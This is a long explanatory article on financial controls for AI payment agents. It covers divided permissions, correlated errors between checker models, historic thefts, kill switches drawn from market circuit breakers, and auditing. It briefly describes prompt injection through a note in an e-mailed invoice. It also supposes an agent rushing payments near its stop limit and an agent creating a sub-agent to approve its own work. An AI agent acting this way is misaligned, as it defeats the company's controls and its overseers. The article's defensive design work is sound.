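- Credentials. If all five use one service account, a login made for software, the payment system can't tell which agent is asking and so can't refuse the wrong one. Shared accounts also weaken the audit trail, according to KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026).
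- A model. KPMG warns that a single flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once.
- Instructions. If somebody copies the line "use the bank details on the latest invoice" into both agents, the approving agent will confirm the entering agent's mistake.
- Input data. Two agents that read the same doctored PDF can both believe it, even if their models come from different companies.

Shared credentials and shared data have each defeated approvals by people, in two of the largest thefts of the past decade.

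### Bangladesh Bank and Bybit

In February 2016, thieves tried to take $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending instructions over Swift, the messaging network that banks use for payments. When BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* appeared, $81 million was still missing. Fortune (2016) reported that the thieves had valid credentials for operators who could create and approve Swift messages, and used them to impersonate those operators. The software confirmed that the right logins had created and approved each message, but it could not detect that the same thieves were using all of them.

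Staff would have looked for the theft afterwards using evidence from the same compromised system. The thieves' malware could delete records of outgoing transfers, change account balances in the logs and alter printed copies of the transfer requests, according to another report in Fortune. Swift later described an attack on another customer in which malware targeted the program staff used to read PDF payment reports.

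Checks outside Bangladesh Bank's own network did better. They flagged 30 of the 35 instructions, but the other five, worth $101 million, went through, according to ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*.

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing the approvers' credentials. Several people had to sign any transfer from the wallet, each with their own key, but they all prepared and reviewed the transfer on the same website, run by another company, Safe. The thieves had changed the site's code so that it displayed a routine transfer while sending the signers' devices a transaction that handed over control of the wallet. The devices showed the real request only in a technical form that was hard to read. Each signer relied on what the website displayed, so the later signatures added almost no information to the first.

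At Bybit, requiring different people to sign with different keys was not enough. A signer would also have needed a program independent of the website to work out what the transaction would do.

A system of AI agents can easily reproduce either failure. If the logins of all five agents are in one file on one server, a thief who gets into that server can give every approval. If the approving agent sees only a summary written by the entering agent, it may, like Bybit's signers, approve a transaction that differs from the one it was shown.

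### Twenty errors or 120

Suppose an agent enters 10,000 invoices and makes honest errors on 2% of them, or 200 invoices. A checker that misses 10% of those errors leaves 20 uncorrected. If the checker tends to make mistakes on the same invoices as the first agent and misses 60% of the errors, it leaves 120.

errors left = items × maker's error rate × share of those errors the checker misses

The share in the last term is the checker's error rate on the 200 invoices that the maker got wrong. A checking model may be wrong on only 2% of all invoices but could be wrong on 60% of those 200 if the same invoices are hard for both models.

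With the earlier figures of $4,000 an invoice and 10% of each bad payment lost for good, an error costs the company $400.

| Share of errors missed | Errors left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 200 | $80,000 |
| 60% | 120 | $48,000 |
| 30% | 60 | $24,000 |
| 10% | 20 | $8,000 |

Even the worst checker in the table saves $32,000, or $3.20 an invoice, far more than using a model to read one is likely to cost. A second model can therefore be worth using even when its errors correlate with the first's. The danger is that a company relaxes its other controls because it expects the savings in the bottom row, but gets those in the 60% row.

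### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the three wrong options at random would have given 33%. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers.

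The 60% here is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the 60% in the invoice example is how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. The difference matters if the checker works out the amount itself and the system compares the two figures. An error then gets through only if both models are wrong and arrive at the same figure. If the checker is wrong on 60% of the maker's errors and matches the maker's figure in 60% of those cases, the comparison misses 36% of the maker's errors and leaves 72 errors instead of 120. Accidental matches should be rarer with invoices, because an amount has far more than three possible wrong values, but two models that both read "250 pcs" as the full order would both write $18,400.

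For the chance that both models are wrong, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, provide better evidence. They had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. For two models with the same error rate p and error correlation ρ:

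share of errors missed = p + ρ × (1 − p)

With p at 8% and ρ at 0.56, this gives 60%, the pessimistic case in the invoice example. If the errors were unrelated, the second model would miss only 8%.

Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, when they paired a leading model with a small open-weight one, whose files anyone can download. But a checker has to be accurate as well as different from the model it checks, and the small models were right only about 66% of the time. At those accuracies, a small model would still miss over 40% of the leading model's errors and object to about a third of its correct answers.

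Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found less overlap in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, which tested whether models could tell if a report or a piece of programming work met a stated requirement. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on programming. If those figures are the shared errors as a proportion of all the errors either model in a pair made, a second model would miss roughly 30% of the first one's errors, leaving about 60 bad invoices. That is about half of 120 but still three times the optimistic figure.

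None of these tests used invoices, so a payables department can't take a miss rate from them. But they suggest that a 10% miss rate is optimistic for a second model that reads the same document.

### Would a different supplier or more models help?

Buying the checker from a different company seems to help less than one would hope. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Google models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tried auditing models of different sizes and families, and neither a larger auditor nor one from another family made the approved verdicts more reliable. However, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and that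 a checker whose answers differ from the maker's catches more errors. The checker's value probably depends on how differently it behaves from the maker, and the developer's name is only a rough guide to that.

Nor can a company make up for this with numbers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

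k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models at the same correlation would never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these "errors" were on sentences that people also dispute, but the models were worth only 2.7 votes even where at least 80% of people agreed. The models tested are older than today's.

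Newer and larger tests also suggest that different models tend to make the same errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed the same 17. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models can share errors without communicating. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that models asked separately for trading advice erred in the same direction, towards expecting prices to rise.

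### Checking against other data

Giving the checker better information may help more than giving it a different model. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs that contained planted errors. One experiment varied only how many lines of the companies' accounts the reviewer could look up.

| Look-ups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
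| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Without look-ups, the reviewer could only judge whether the brief seemed plausible, and it caught no errors. The test used only 25 faulty briefs at each level, and the errors were planted, so it doesn't show how a model handles text it is inclined to misread. It is still strong evidence that a checker needs the source data.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows what can happen without it. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, reviewed code that other models had written, some of it based on false assumptions. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. If the pump company's checker were that lenient, it would let through at least 154 of the 200 errors. If it were that strict, it would send at least 4,000 good invoices to a person, who would need more than 260 hours to clear them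 at four minutes each. The reviewers in that study had limited information, and access to more data might have changed the result.

### A model, a rule or a person?

A fixed rule is a good first checker for anything the company can express as a comparison. For example, a rule can multiply the quantity in the warehouse's delivery record by the price on the order. For 250 seals, the result is $11,500, regardless of how the agent interpreted the invoice. The rule doesn't process the invoice's wording, so hidden text can't affect it.

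*Priced, not passed* (2026) compared fixed rules with an inexpensive model on simulated accounts. Adding the model to the rules caught about one real error for every 14 false alarms. At four minutes an alert and $60 an hour, each catch would cost about $60 in staff time, which is worthwhile if the average error loses the company $400. The comparison favoured the rules, because they were built to mirror the program that created the errors. When the researchers reworded some records, the model found 20 of 45 errors. A model is therefore most useful where the wording varies too much for a rule.

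Software of a different design may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested programs that choose from a fixed set of answers and write no text. When one such program, Jev, was confidently wrong, language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were unrelated. Much of the testing involved grading essays and conversations, where people disagree too, so the overlap may be smaller for invoices. Jev and the language models were also judging the same text, whereas the delivery rule uses different evidence, a warehouse count.

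People's errors seem to be less alike than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. The figure for people compares them with each other, not with a model, so it only suggests that a person would catch what a model misses. A human checker also has to be attentive. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and its classifier did better. At that rate, a human checker would miss about 173 of the 200 errors, more than a second model that misses 60%.

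The company should therefore run the rules on every routine invoice, use a second model with its own access to the records when the wording matters, and send disagreements to a person.

### Setting up the pump company's agents

The company first gives each agent its own identity, with a separate login and only the permissions its task requires. No agent should be able to widen its own permissions. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, enforces this rule but lets an agent pass permissions to agents it creates. The company should therefore count a created agent's permissions as its creator's too. Otherwise, an invoice agent could create another agent and use it as an approver.

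The next step is a table of permissions that no single party may combine.

| Permission | Who has it | Keep apart from | What one party could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | Supplier agent drafts, purchasing manager approves after a call | Entering or approving invoices, releasing payments | Invent a supplier and pay it |
| Raise a purchase order | Purchasing agent | Recording deliveries, approving invoices | Order and pay for goods that never arrive |
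| Record a delivery | Warehouse clerk | Ordering, entering invoices | Confirm a false delivery |
| Enter an invoice | Invoice agent | Approving it, releasing payments | Approve its own mistake or a forged invoice |
| Approve an invoice | Fixed rules up to $2,500, supervisor above that | Entering invoices, changing the rules | Let a bad invoice through |
| Release a payment | Treasury system, with a key no agent can read | Everything above | Pay without an approval |
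| Reconcile the bank and the ledger | Reconciliation agent, which can read both but change neither | Posting entries, releasing payments | Invent an entry to hide a payment |
| Change an agent's instructions, model or permissions | Systems administrator | Approving any agent's output | Make an agent prepare a theft, then approve it |

With these permissions, the Harbour Seals fraud fails at the first step, because the purchasing manager has to call the supplier and confirm that the company wants to buy from it. Even if the manager is careless, the thief still needs a purchase order and a warehouse record.

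The last row matters more with agents than with clerks. An employee who wants a clerk to help with fraud has to persuade the clerk, but an administrator can change an agent's behavior by editing some text. COSO also recommends keeping configuration separate from approval. If the same administrator can edit both the invoice agent and the approval rules, a second person should have to approve every change.

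Duties can be properly divided within each system while controls still fail across systems. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed technology company with agents in its sales, accounting, purchasing and personnel systems. No agent had conflicting access, and every access review passed. But when the sales agent closed a deal, the others booked the revenue, bought outside services and raised commissions, and nobody looked at the whole transaction. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 deals on which the company had paid more in commission than it earned. PwC, the consultancy that published the account, sells help with such problems, and the company may be a composite, but the mechanism is plausible.

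The company has to test the whole chain of agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a check that runs before a team of agents starts. It lists what each agent can do and draws a link wherever one agent writes data that another reads. It then looks for agents that, through those links, reach a combination of powers that no single agent is allowed to have. In the paper's example attack, an e-mailed invoice contains a note addressed to any AI assistant. An agent can safely read this e-mail if it passes on only checked fields, such as the amount and the order number, because the note then doesn't reach the other agents.

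The pump company can trace on paper every route from an incoming e-mail to a payment. Each route should include at least one check that the sender can't influence. The company can then send an invoice from a fake supplier through a test copy of the systems and see how far it gets.

Finally, checking software should work from the original records, as the human checkers do, and should have its own connection to each system. Each approval it gives should apply to one exact payment. In *L3M*, an approval specifies the exact content that will run, so nobody can swap it afterwards. This stops an agent from getting approval for $11,500 and then sending $18,400. It would not have prevented the Bybit theft, because the signers there did sign the transaction that emptied the wallet.

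### Is the extra machinery worth it?

More agents mean more logins to protect, more software to update and more places for a payment to get stuck. If a payment needs five agents and each is working 99% of the time, about one payment in 20 will have to wait. More roles can also make results worse. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single model with a group in which some models proposed findings and another audited them. The single model was right on 186 of 300 claims, while the group was right on 153 to 164, mostly because it declined to decide on almost half. Using the group's verdict where it reached one and the single model's everywhere else raised the total to 195, but asking the single model five times and taking a vote produced 196 at a similar cost.

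There is less evidence from real payables work. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that separate critics caught three errors in data taken from invoices, such as missing invoice numbers. This shows that critics can help, but not how many errors they missed or whether a simple check for blank fields would have worked as well.

This is a good argument against adding models by default, but a much weaker one against separate permissions, which don't require extra models. The pump company can run one model under several identities, and ordinary software can block a forbidden request in milliseconds. Someone has to set up the logins and keep the table current, but that is a modest amount of work for a company with five agents.

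A company should add a second model only if it catches enough errors to justify its cost. To test this, the company can mix 100 invoices that its agent got wrong with correct ones and count how many errors the second model catches and how many good invoices it rejects. If it catches 40 of the 100 and the agent's error rate is 0.5%, it saves an average of about 80 cents per $4,000 invoice. That probably covers the cost of the model, provided it doesn't send many good invoices to a person.

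Segregation of duties can still separate powers when AI agents do the work. A thief who deceives the invoice agent can't add a supplier or release a payment, however fast the agent works, as long as different people control those powers and no single login or server gives access to them all. But segregation doesn't automatically provide the second opinion that a human colleague would. A company has to build that check from separate data, since a second agent that reads the same invoice is a poor substitute.

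## Stopping an agent that has gone wrong

Some bad payments will get past the limits, the checkers and the divided duties. From then on, the loss depends on how quickly the company can stop the agent.

A kill switch stops only one firm's transactions and, where possible, cancels those still pending. A circuit breaker is an automatic pause that a market or payment system imposes on its users, whoever caused the trouble. A company with an AI agent needs its own kill switch, because a circuit breaker won't trip when one company pays its suppliers twice.

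### What a stop involves

A full stop takes four steps, and their order matters.

1. Block new payments. The payment system has to do this. An instruction telling the agent to stop works only if the agent interprets it correctly, and its interpretation may be what has gone wrong.
2. Cancel pending payments where the bank still allows it. Staff need their own login for this.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials, including open sessions and the logins of any agents it created. If only the agent's login can cancel a queued payment, revoking it too early leaves nobody able to cancel.
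4. Record the state, meaning the agent's instructions and model version, what it had read, and the status of every payment. Some of this may exist only in the running program's memory, so someone has to save it before shutting the program down.

A script can do all four in under a minute, provided the company wrote it beforehand.

### A five-second pause

The best-known automatic stop in finance came during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the staff report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator.

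At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

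High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought the first contracts and then began trading them with each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although few buyers had arrived who would hold the contracts. By 2:45:27 the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level.

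A second later, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused E-mini trading. Duffy (2010) told Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* that the pause begins when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise move the price too far, in this case by six index points. For five seconds the exchange matched no orders, but traders could still place, change or cancel most orders. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose by nearly 4% in three minutes. The fund company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

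### Did the pause end the fall?

The regulators' staff thought the pause had given traders time to reassess and algorithms time to reset. Duffy also credited the pause, though he had an interest in doing so as executive chairman of CME's parent company. But his timeline shows several firms buying again just before the pause began, so the market may already have started to turn.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, suggest another possible reason for the recovery. During the fall, reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later, so traders saw stale prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards, shortly after the CME pause. Traders may have withdrawn because they didn't trust the data and returned when the label made the problem clear. Aldrich and colleagues call this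 explanation preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. Because the pause and the labelling happened within moments of each other in a single crash, it is hard to separate their effects.

The pause in futures trading didn't protect shares, which traded elsewhere. After the futures had steadied, Accenture's share price dropped from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices fell, which left few buyers. Each of those pauses was probably sensible for the firm that made it. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but a company can't count on having its payments reversed in the same way.

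### More than a thousand halts

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges adopted rules that keep each share's price within a band and pause trading when it moves too far. On 24 August 2015, after Asian markets fell overnight, these rules triggered 1,278 trading halts. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. Those products averaged more than three halts each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

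A fund is hard to price when the shares it holds aren't trading. By 9:35 a.m., five minutes after the market opened, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC staff's findings. Late openings can't fully explain the funds' falls, because a fund holding Nasdaq shares, which had opened on time, also fell much further than those shares did. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by the SEC economists Gerig and Murphy, attributes the fund halts to a spike in trading combined with a withdrawal of buyers and sellers, so the halts were partly a result of the disorder.

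The rules for halting and reopening trading seem to have prolonged the August ETF rout. The SEC's staff found that narrow price bands at the NYSE Arca exchange slowed the rebound after a halt and may have caused further delays, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the fund industry's trade body, ICI, argues that the halts themselves worked but the reopenings did not, because some exchanges sent waiting orders back to brokers while others kept them. Some halts came within a minute of trading starting or restarting.

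Meanwhile, the market-wide circuit breaker never triggered, because it required a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index. The published index, which still used Friday's closing prices for shares that hadn't opened, fell only 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking it fell 7.8%. An automatic trigger for an AI agent can fail in the same way if it compares payments with yesterday's ledger. The system should treat missing or old data as a reason to stop.

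### Do traders rush for the exit?

If traders expect a halt, they may hurry to sell before it begins, which can trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the evidence for it is mixed. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with a circuit breaker and found that prices become more volatile as they near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Their market data supported the model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the magnet effect of separate price limits on individual shares grew as much as six-fold as the market neared a general halt, but the evidence came from only a small group of shares.

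By contrast, Clapham (2018) found in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* that trading slowed near the threshold and that prices reversed before halts triggered by a fall. This was true whether or not traders knew the threshold. The results may differ because the studies that found a magnet effect were of market-wide halts, which leave traders nowhere else to sell.

An AI agent told to pay everything on time might rush payments if it can see that it is close to the limit at which it will be stopped, even though it has no money of its own at stake. Department heads might push their own invoices to the front of the queue for the same reason. The company can avoid some of this by not showing the agent how close it is to the limit.

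### What EU rules require of a trading firm

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires a trading firm to have a kill switch. Under Article 12, the firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets it stop one algorithm and leave the others running.

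ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm can use several switches and written procedures instead of a single button wired to every system, as long as one decision is enough to immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

Article 16 requires the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor the algorithm in real time, with systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also test its out-of-hours contacts, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. Under the regulation's opening chapter, *General organisational requirements*, compliance staff must always have access to the kill switch or to somebody who does.

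The five-second limit applies only to the alert. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline. At Knight Capital's average pace, the positions would have grown by about $12 million in the five seconds an alert can take.

A kill switch also cancels only unexecuted orders, so even with one, Knight would still have owned every share its router had bought. Article 14 therefore requires a plan for managing what remains and a way to shut down without disrupting the market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own kill switch, for instance to cancel a firm's orders at its request when the firm can't cancel them itself. A company should ask its bank for the same service, with a phone number that somebody answers at night.

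### Choosing the triggers

These rules concern trading programs, but most of them suit an agent that pays invoices. An ordinary program outside the agent's control should stop it when any of the following happens:

- The agent reaches a velocity limit.
- The system refuses several payments in a short time, say three in ten minutes. ESMA similarly expects repeated soft blocks to alert monitoring staff, since a run of small warnings can reveal a fault that no single one would.
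- A reconciliation fails. The monthly comparison at the pump company is far too slow for this. RTS 6 requires trading firms to reconcile in real time where exchanges and brokers supply the data, and a company could compare payments with approved invoices every minute.

Even one refused payment to an unfamiliar account may justify stopping the agent, because somebody could have deceived it. For weaker signs, the system can hold payments to one supplier and let the rest continue.

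### Who may press the switch

Anyone who watches the agent, including the payables clerk on duty and the supervisor on call, should be able to stop it without asking permission. The company should make clear that nobody will be punished for an honest false alarm. Restarting the agent should require two people, one of whom doesn't run it, and the agent should have no way to lift the stop.

A company shouldn't need a vendor's consent to stop the vendor's agent. ESMA expects trading firms to keep an unconditional power to suspend an algorithm that another company provides. If an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the company can still block it at its own payment system or bank.

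Out-of-hours contacts are at least as important as the off switch. At BMP in Brazil, a theft continued for three hours after an executive heard about it.

### A drill at two in the morning

For example, the agent from the exposure calculation pays 20 invoices a minute, averaging $4,000 each. At 02:00 it starts a month-end run of 2,400 invoices, worth $9.6 million. After a software update the previous evening, it treats each bank confirmation as an error and pays again, with a new reference and an extra letter on the invoice number, so the duplicate check misses the second payment.

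The agent now makes 40 payments a minute, and the duplicates cost $80,000 a minute. Half of all the payments are instant. The rest wait in a queue until the bank processes them at 6 a.m.

The payment system counts payments that repeat an earlier payee and amount, and raises an alarm at the fifth. In the first version of the drill, the alarm only calls the supervisor, while in the second it also stops the agent. All the times are invented, and a real drill would use measured ones.

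| Step | Alarm only | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| First duplicate | 02:00:00 | 02:00:00 |
| Alarm at the fifth duplicate | 02:00:12 | 02:00:12 |
| Supervisor answers the phone | 02:08 | 02:08 |
| Supervisor logs in | 02:15 | 02:15 |
| Supervisor identifies the fault | 02:24 | 02:24 |
| Treasurer gives permission to stop | 02:29 | Not needed |
| New payments blocked | 02:30 | 02:00:12 |
| Queued payments cancelled | 02:35 | 02:00:20 |
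| Credentials revoked | 02:40 | 02:00:25 |
| State recorded | 02:50 | 02:00:40 |
| Duplicates sent | 600 ($2.4 million) | 4 ($16,000) |
| Duplicates already settled | 300 ($1.2 million) | 2 ($8,000) |

Detection takes 12 seconds in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from the half hour in which people respond. If the supervisor didn't need permission, the agent would stop at 02:25 and send $400,000 less in duplicates. If the supervisor stopped it a minute after logging in, before looking for the cause, the duplicates would total $1.28 million. A stop button on the supervisor's phone could cut that to $720,000.

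If nobody answers the phone, the velocity limit is the last protection. Suppose the company has set it at $12 million for the night to leave room for the month-end run. The agent reaches the limit at 03:15, after sending $6 million in duplicates.

### What a false stop costs

The automatic trigger will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly. For example, a company that rents six identical storage units from one landlord might make six identical payments and set off the trigger.

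Suppose each false stop costs $500 in call-outs and staff time, and the company again never recovers 10% of each bad payment. The settled duplicates then cost it $120,000 in the first version of the drill and $800 in the second, so the trigger is worth having even if it causes 200 false stops for every real fault.

In practice the limit is much lower, because a supervisor who gets up for a false alarm every week will soon restart the agent without checking why it stopped. The company should list known repeat payments, such as the rent, so that they don't count.

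False stops do more harm when the work can't wait. Stopping an agent that pays wages can make the firm miss payday, and stopping one that trades may leave the firm with positions it can't sell. The Flash Crash also suggests a danger when many firms stop together. If thousands of companies used the same vendor's agent with the same trigger, one faulty update could stop every agent and leave all the companies' suppliers unpaid on the same morning.

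### Continuing by hand

On 6 May 2010, some trading firms switched to manual trading when their systems paused. MarketWatch reports that they could handle only some of their usual securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

A payables department would have the same problem. At three minutes an invoice, the 2,400 invoices would take one person 120 hours. Two people can pay 160 in a four-hour morning, so the company needs a list of what to pay first, such as wages, taxes and suppliers who would otherwise stop delivering. Staff also need logins that still work when the agent's don't, and recent practice using them.

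The size limits and second approvals have to apply to manual payments too. Otherwise a thief could trigger a stop and then send an urgent invoice to an overworked clerk.

### Half-finished and settled payments

Stopping an agent can cause a duplicate payment, as a dropped connection can, if the stop comes after a payment has completed but before the agent has posted it to the ledger.

The system should record each payment and its reference before sending it. After a stop, someone compares those records with the bank's. The company can send unsent payments later and cancel queued ones. It should post settled payments to the ledger and leave any payment of unknown status alone until the bank confirms what happened.

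In the drill, the quickest way to clear the queue is to cancel everything sent since 02:00, including the genuine payments, and resend the genuine ones later in the morning. But every system has to treat the original payments as cancelled. If the accounting software sends them again while the bank still has the originals, the company will repeat the exchanges' mistake of August 2015.

The bank can't cancel the 300 settled duplicate payments, so the company has to ask each supplier for the money back or deduct it from the supplier's next invoice. If the payments had gone to a thief, staff would need to call the receiving banks within minutes, before restoring any ordinary work.

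### Starting again

US exchanges changed their rules for resuming trading in a paused share after August 2015. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading ten minutes into a pause even if the share's main exchange hadn't reopened it. Under the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), the pause lasts until the main exchange reopens the share, unless a technical fault prevents it. Trading can't resume without price bands in force. The exchanges expected these changes to reduce repeat halts.

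A company can give one person responsibility for the restart and allow no payments until every limit is working. Before the restart, someone has to find the cause and a colleague has to review the repair, because a hurried repair at Knight Capital spread the fault to every server.

The agent should then start with a small batch, which in the drill might be 20 invoices with a total limit of $90,000. If the fault is still there, the duplicates can't exceed about $45,000, and the supervisor will see them when comparing the batch with the bank's record. After a clean batch, the agent can pay 200 invoices, and then the rest.

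Markets sometimes restart with looser limits instead. If a technical fault keeps the main exchange closed, the price bands are three times their normal width for the first 30 seconds of trading, because a narrow band can keep a share from reaching its proper price and cause another halt. Invoice amounts are fixed, so a tight limit on a restarted agent only makes some suppliers wait a few more hours for payment.

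## Testing the controls and proving they work

A company can't tell that its limits work just because nothing has gone wrong lately. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, applies the same principle to controls over financial reporting. Its standard *AS 2201* requires auditors to test a control directly, rather than infer that it is effective from finding no errors in the accounts.

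### How auditors test a control

The auditor first asks whether the control would prevent or detect serious errors and fraud if competent people operated it as intended, then checks whether it was operated that way. Suppose the pump company's supervisor approves every invoice above $2,500 but sees only a summary written by the agent. That is a design fault, and the supervisor can't fix it by being more diligent. If the supervisor sees the original documents but a colleague used the supervisor's login for two weeks in August, the control is well designed but wasn't operated as intended.

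The PCAOB ranks four ways to test whether a control works, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and repeating the check. Asking is never enough on its own. An auditor who inspects the signature on an invoice has weaker evidence than one who compares the invoice with the order and gets the same answer as the original check.

People are inconsistent, so auditors test a manual control on a sample of items. The riskier the control, the more evidence they need, but a control can lapse occasionally and still count as effective.

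Fatigue doesn't affect an entirely automated control, so the auditor may test it once and rely on that result in later years, a practice called benchmarking. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, gives the example of software that matches an invoice to an order and a delivery. The tester enters one case that should pass and one that should fail, and checks both results. The auditor can skip the test the next year after verifying that the program hasn't changed, provided the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. The auditor also has to consider the data the program uses, because a correct program with a corrupted price table gives wrong answers. After a while, the auditor tests the control again to set a new baseline.

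An audit has a narrower purpose than a company's own testing. The auditor looks for weaknesses that could make the accounts materially wrong, and needn't search for smaller ones. A $240,000 loss caused by a runaway agent could seriously damage a small firm's results for the year but have little effect on a large firm's audit.

### Why an AI agent fits neither method

An agent's performance varies, as a person's does, but an agent handles far more items. If an agent makes 9,600 payments a day, an error rate too low to show up in a small sample can still produce dozens of bad payments each day.

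Benchmarking is also a poor fit for agents. It suits a control that the auditor can match to a defined program, that rarely changes, and that has a reliable record of changes. An agent's behaviour can change when a vendor makes an unannounced update or someone edits an instruction, and it can vary even when nothing has changed. Testing one passing case and one failing case is therefore poor evidence of how the agent will handle the next invoice.

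However, the limits around the agent can be ordinary programs. The pump company can test its $2,500 block with a payment of $2,500, which should pass, and one of $2,500.01, which shouldn't. It can then rely on the block until somebody changes it. This is another reason to keep limits outside the agent. If the agent enforced its own limit, the company would have to test that limit the way it tests the agent's judgment, with hundreds of cases repeated after every update.

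### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO published its guidance on 23 February 2026 and kept its existing internal control framework. In the guidance, COSO tells companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence, and to match the amount of human checking to the risk.

Under COSO's working definition, management relies on AI when the AI's output is part of the evidence that a financial reporting control works. For example, management relies on AI if the software matches ledger entries to documents and a manager approves them after looking only at the software's output. The company then has to record the prompt, the configuration and the model version, justify its sampling, explain how it resolved exceptions, and keep the evidence. It may need less evidence if the software only suggests matches and a person repeats the matching on all the items or a sample, because management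 is then not relying on the AI.

The words "or a sample" allow very weak checks. Suppose a manager repeats 25 of the day's 9,600 matches. If 1% of the matches are wrong, the manager has only a 22% chance of finding at least one error. Yet this arrangement appears to fit the example of non-reliance, which has lighter requirements. A company that wants those lighter requirements should first show that its sample is large enough to be likely to catch errors.

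COSO also wants companies to control changes to prompts and thresholds as they would other system settings, with approvals, a version history and a way to reverse them. In its example, an agent posts reconciliations to the ledger by itself only when its confidence in a match is above a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. People review everything else. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a record of the evidence, sampling of postings afterwards, and regular monitoring of the model's behaviour.

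Suppose entries post without review when the model's confidence is at least 95%, and a clerk wants to lower that threshold to 90% to clear a month-end backlog. The change takes seconds and could let thousands more entries through unread, so it needs several approvals. Somebody also has to test the threshold by comparing the model's scores with the correct answers, because a model that reports 95% confidence may not be right 95% of the time.

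### How far the guidance deals with speed

COSO warns that automation can scale errors as well as efficiency, and asks companies choosing controls to consider how fast harm can spread. But it sets no cap on volume, no time limit for an agent to stop, and no sample size.

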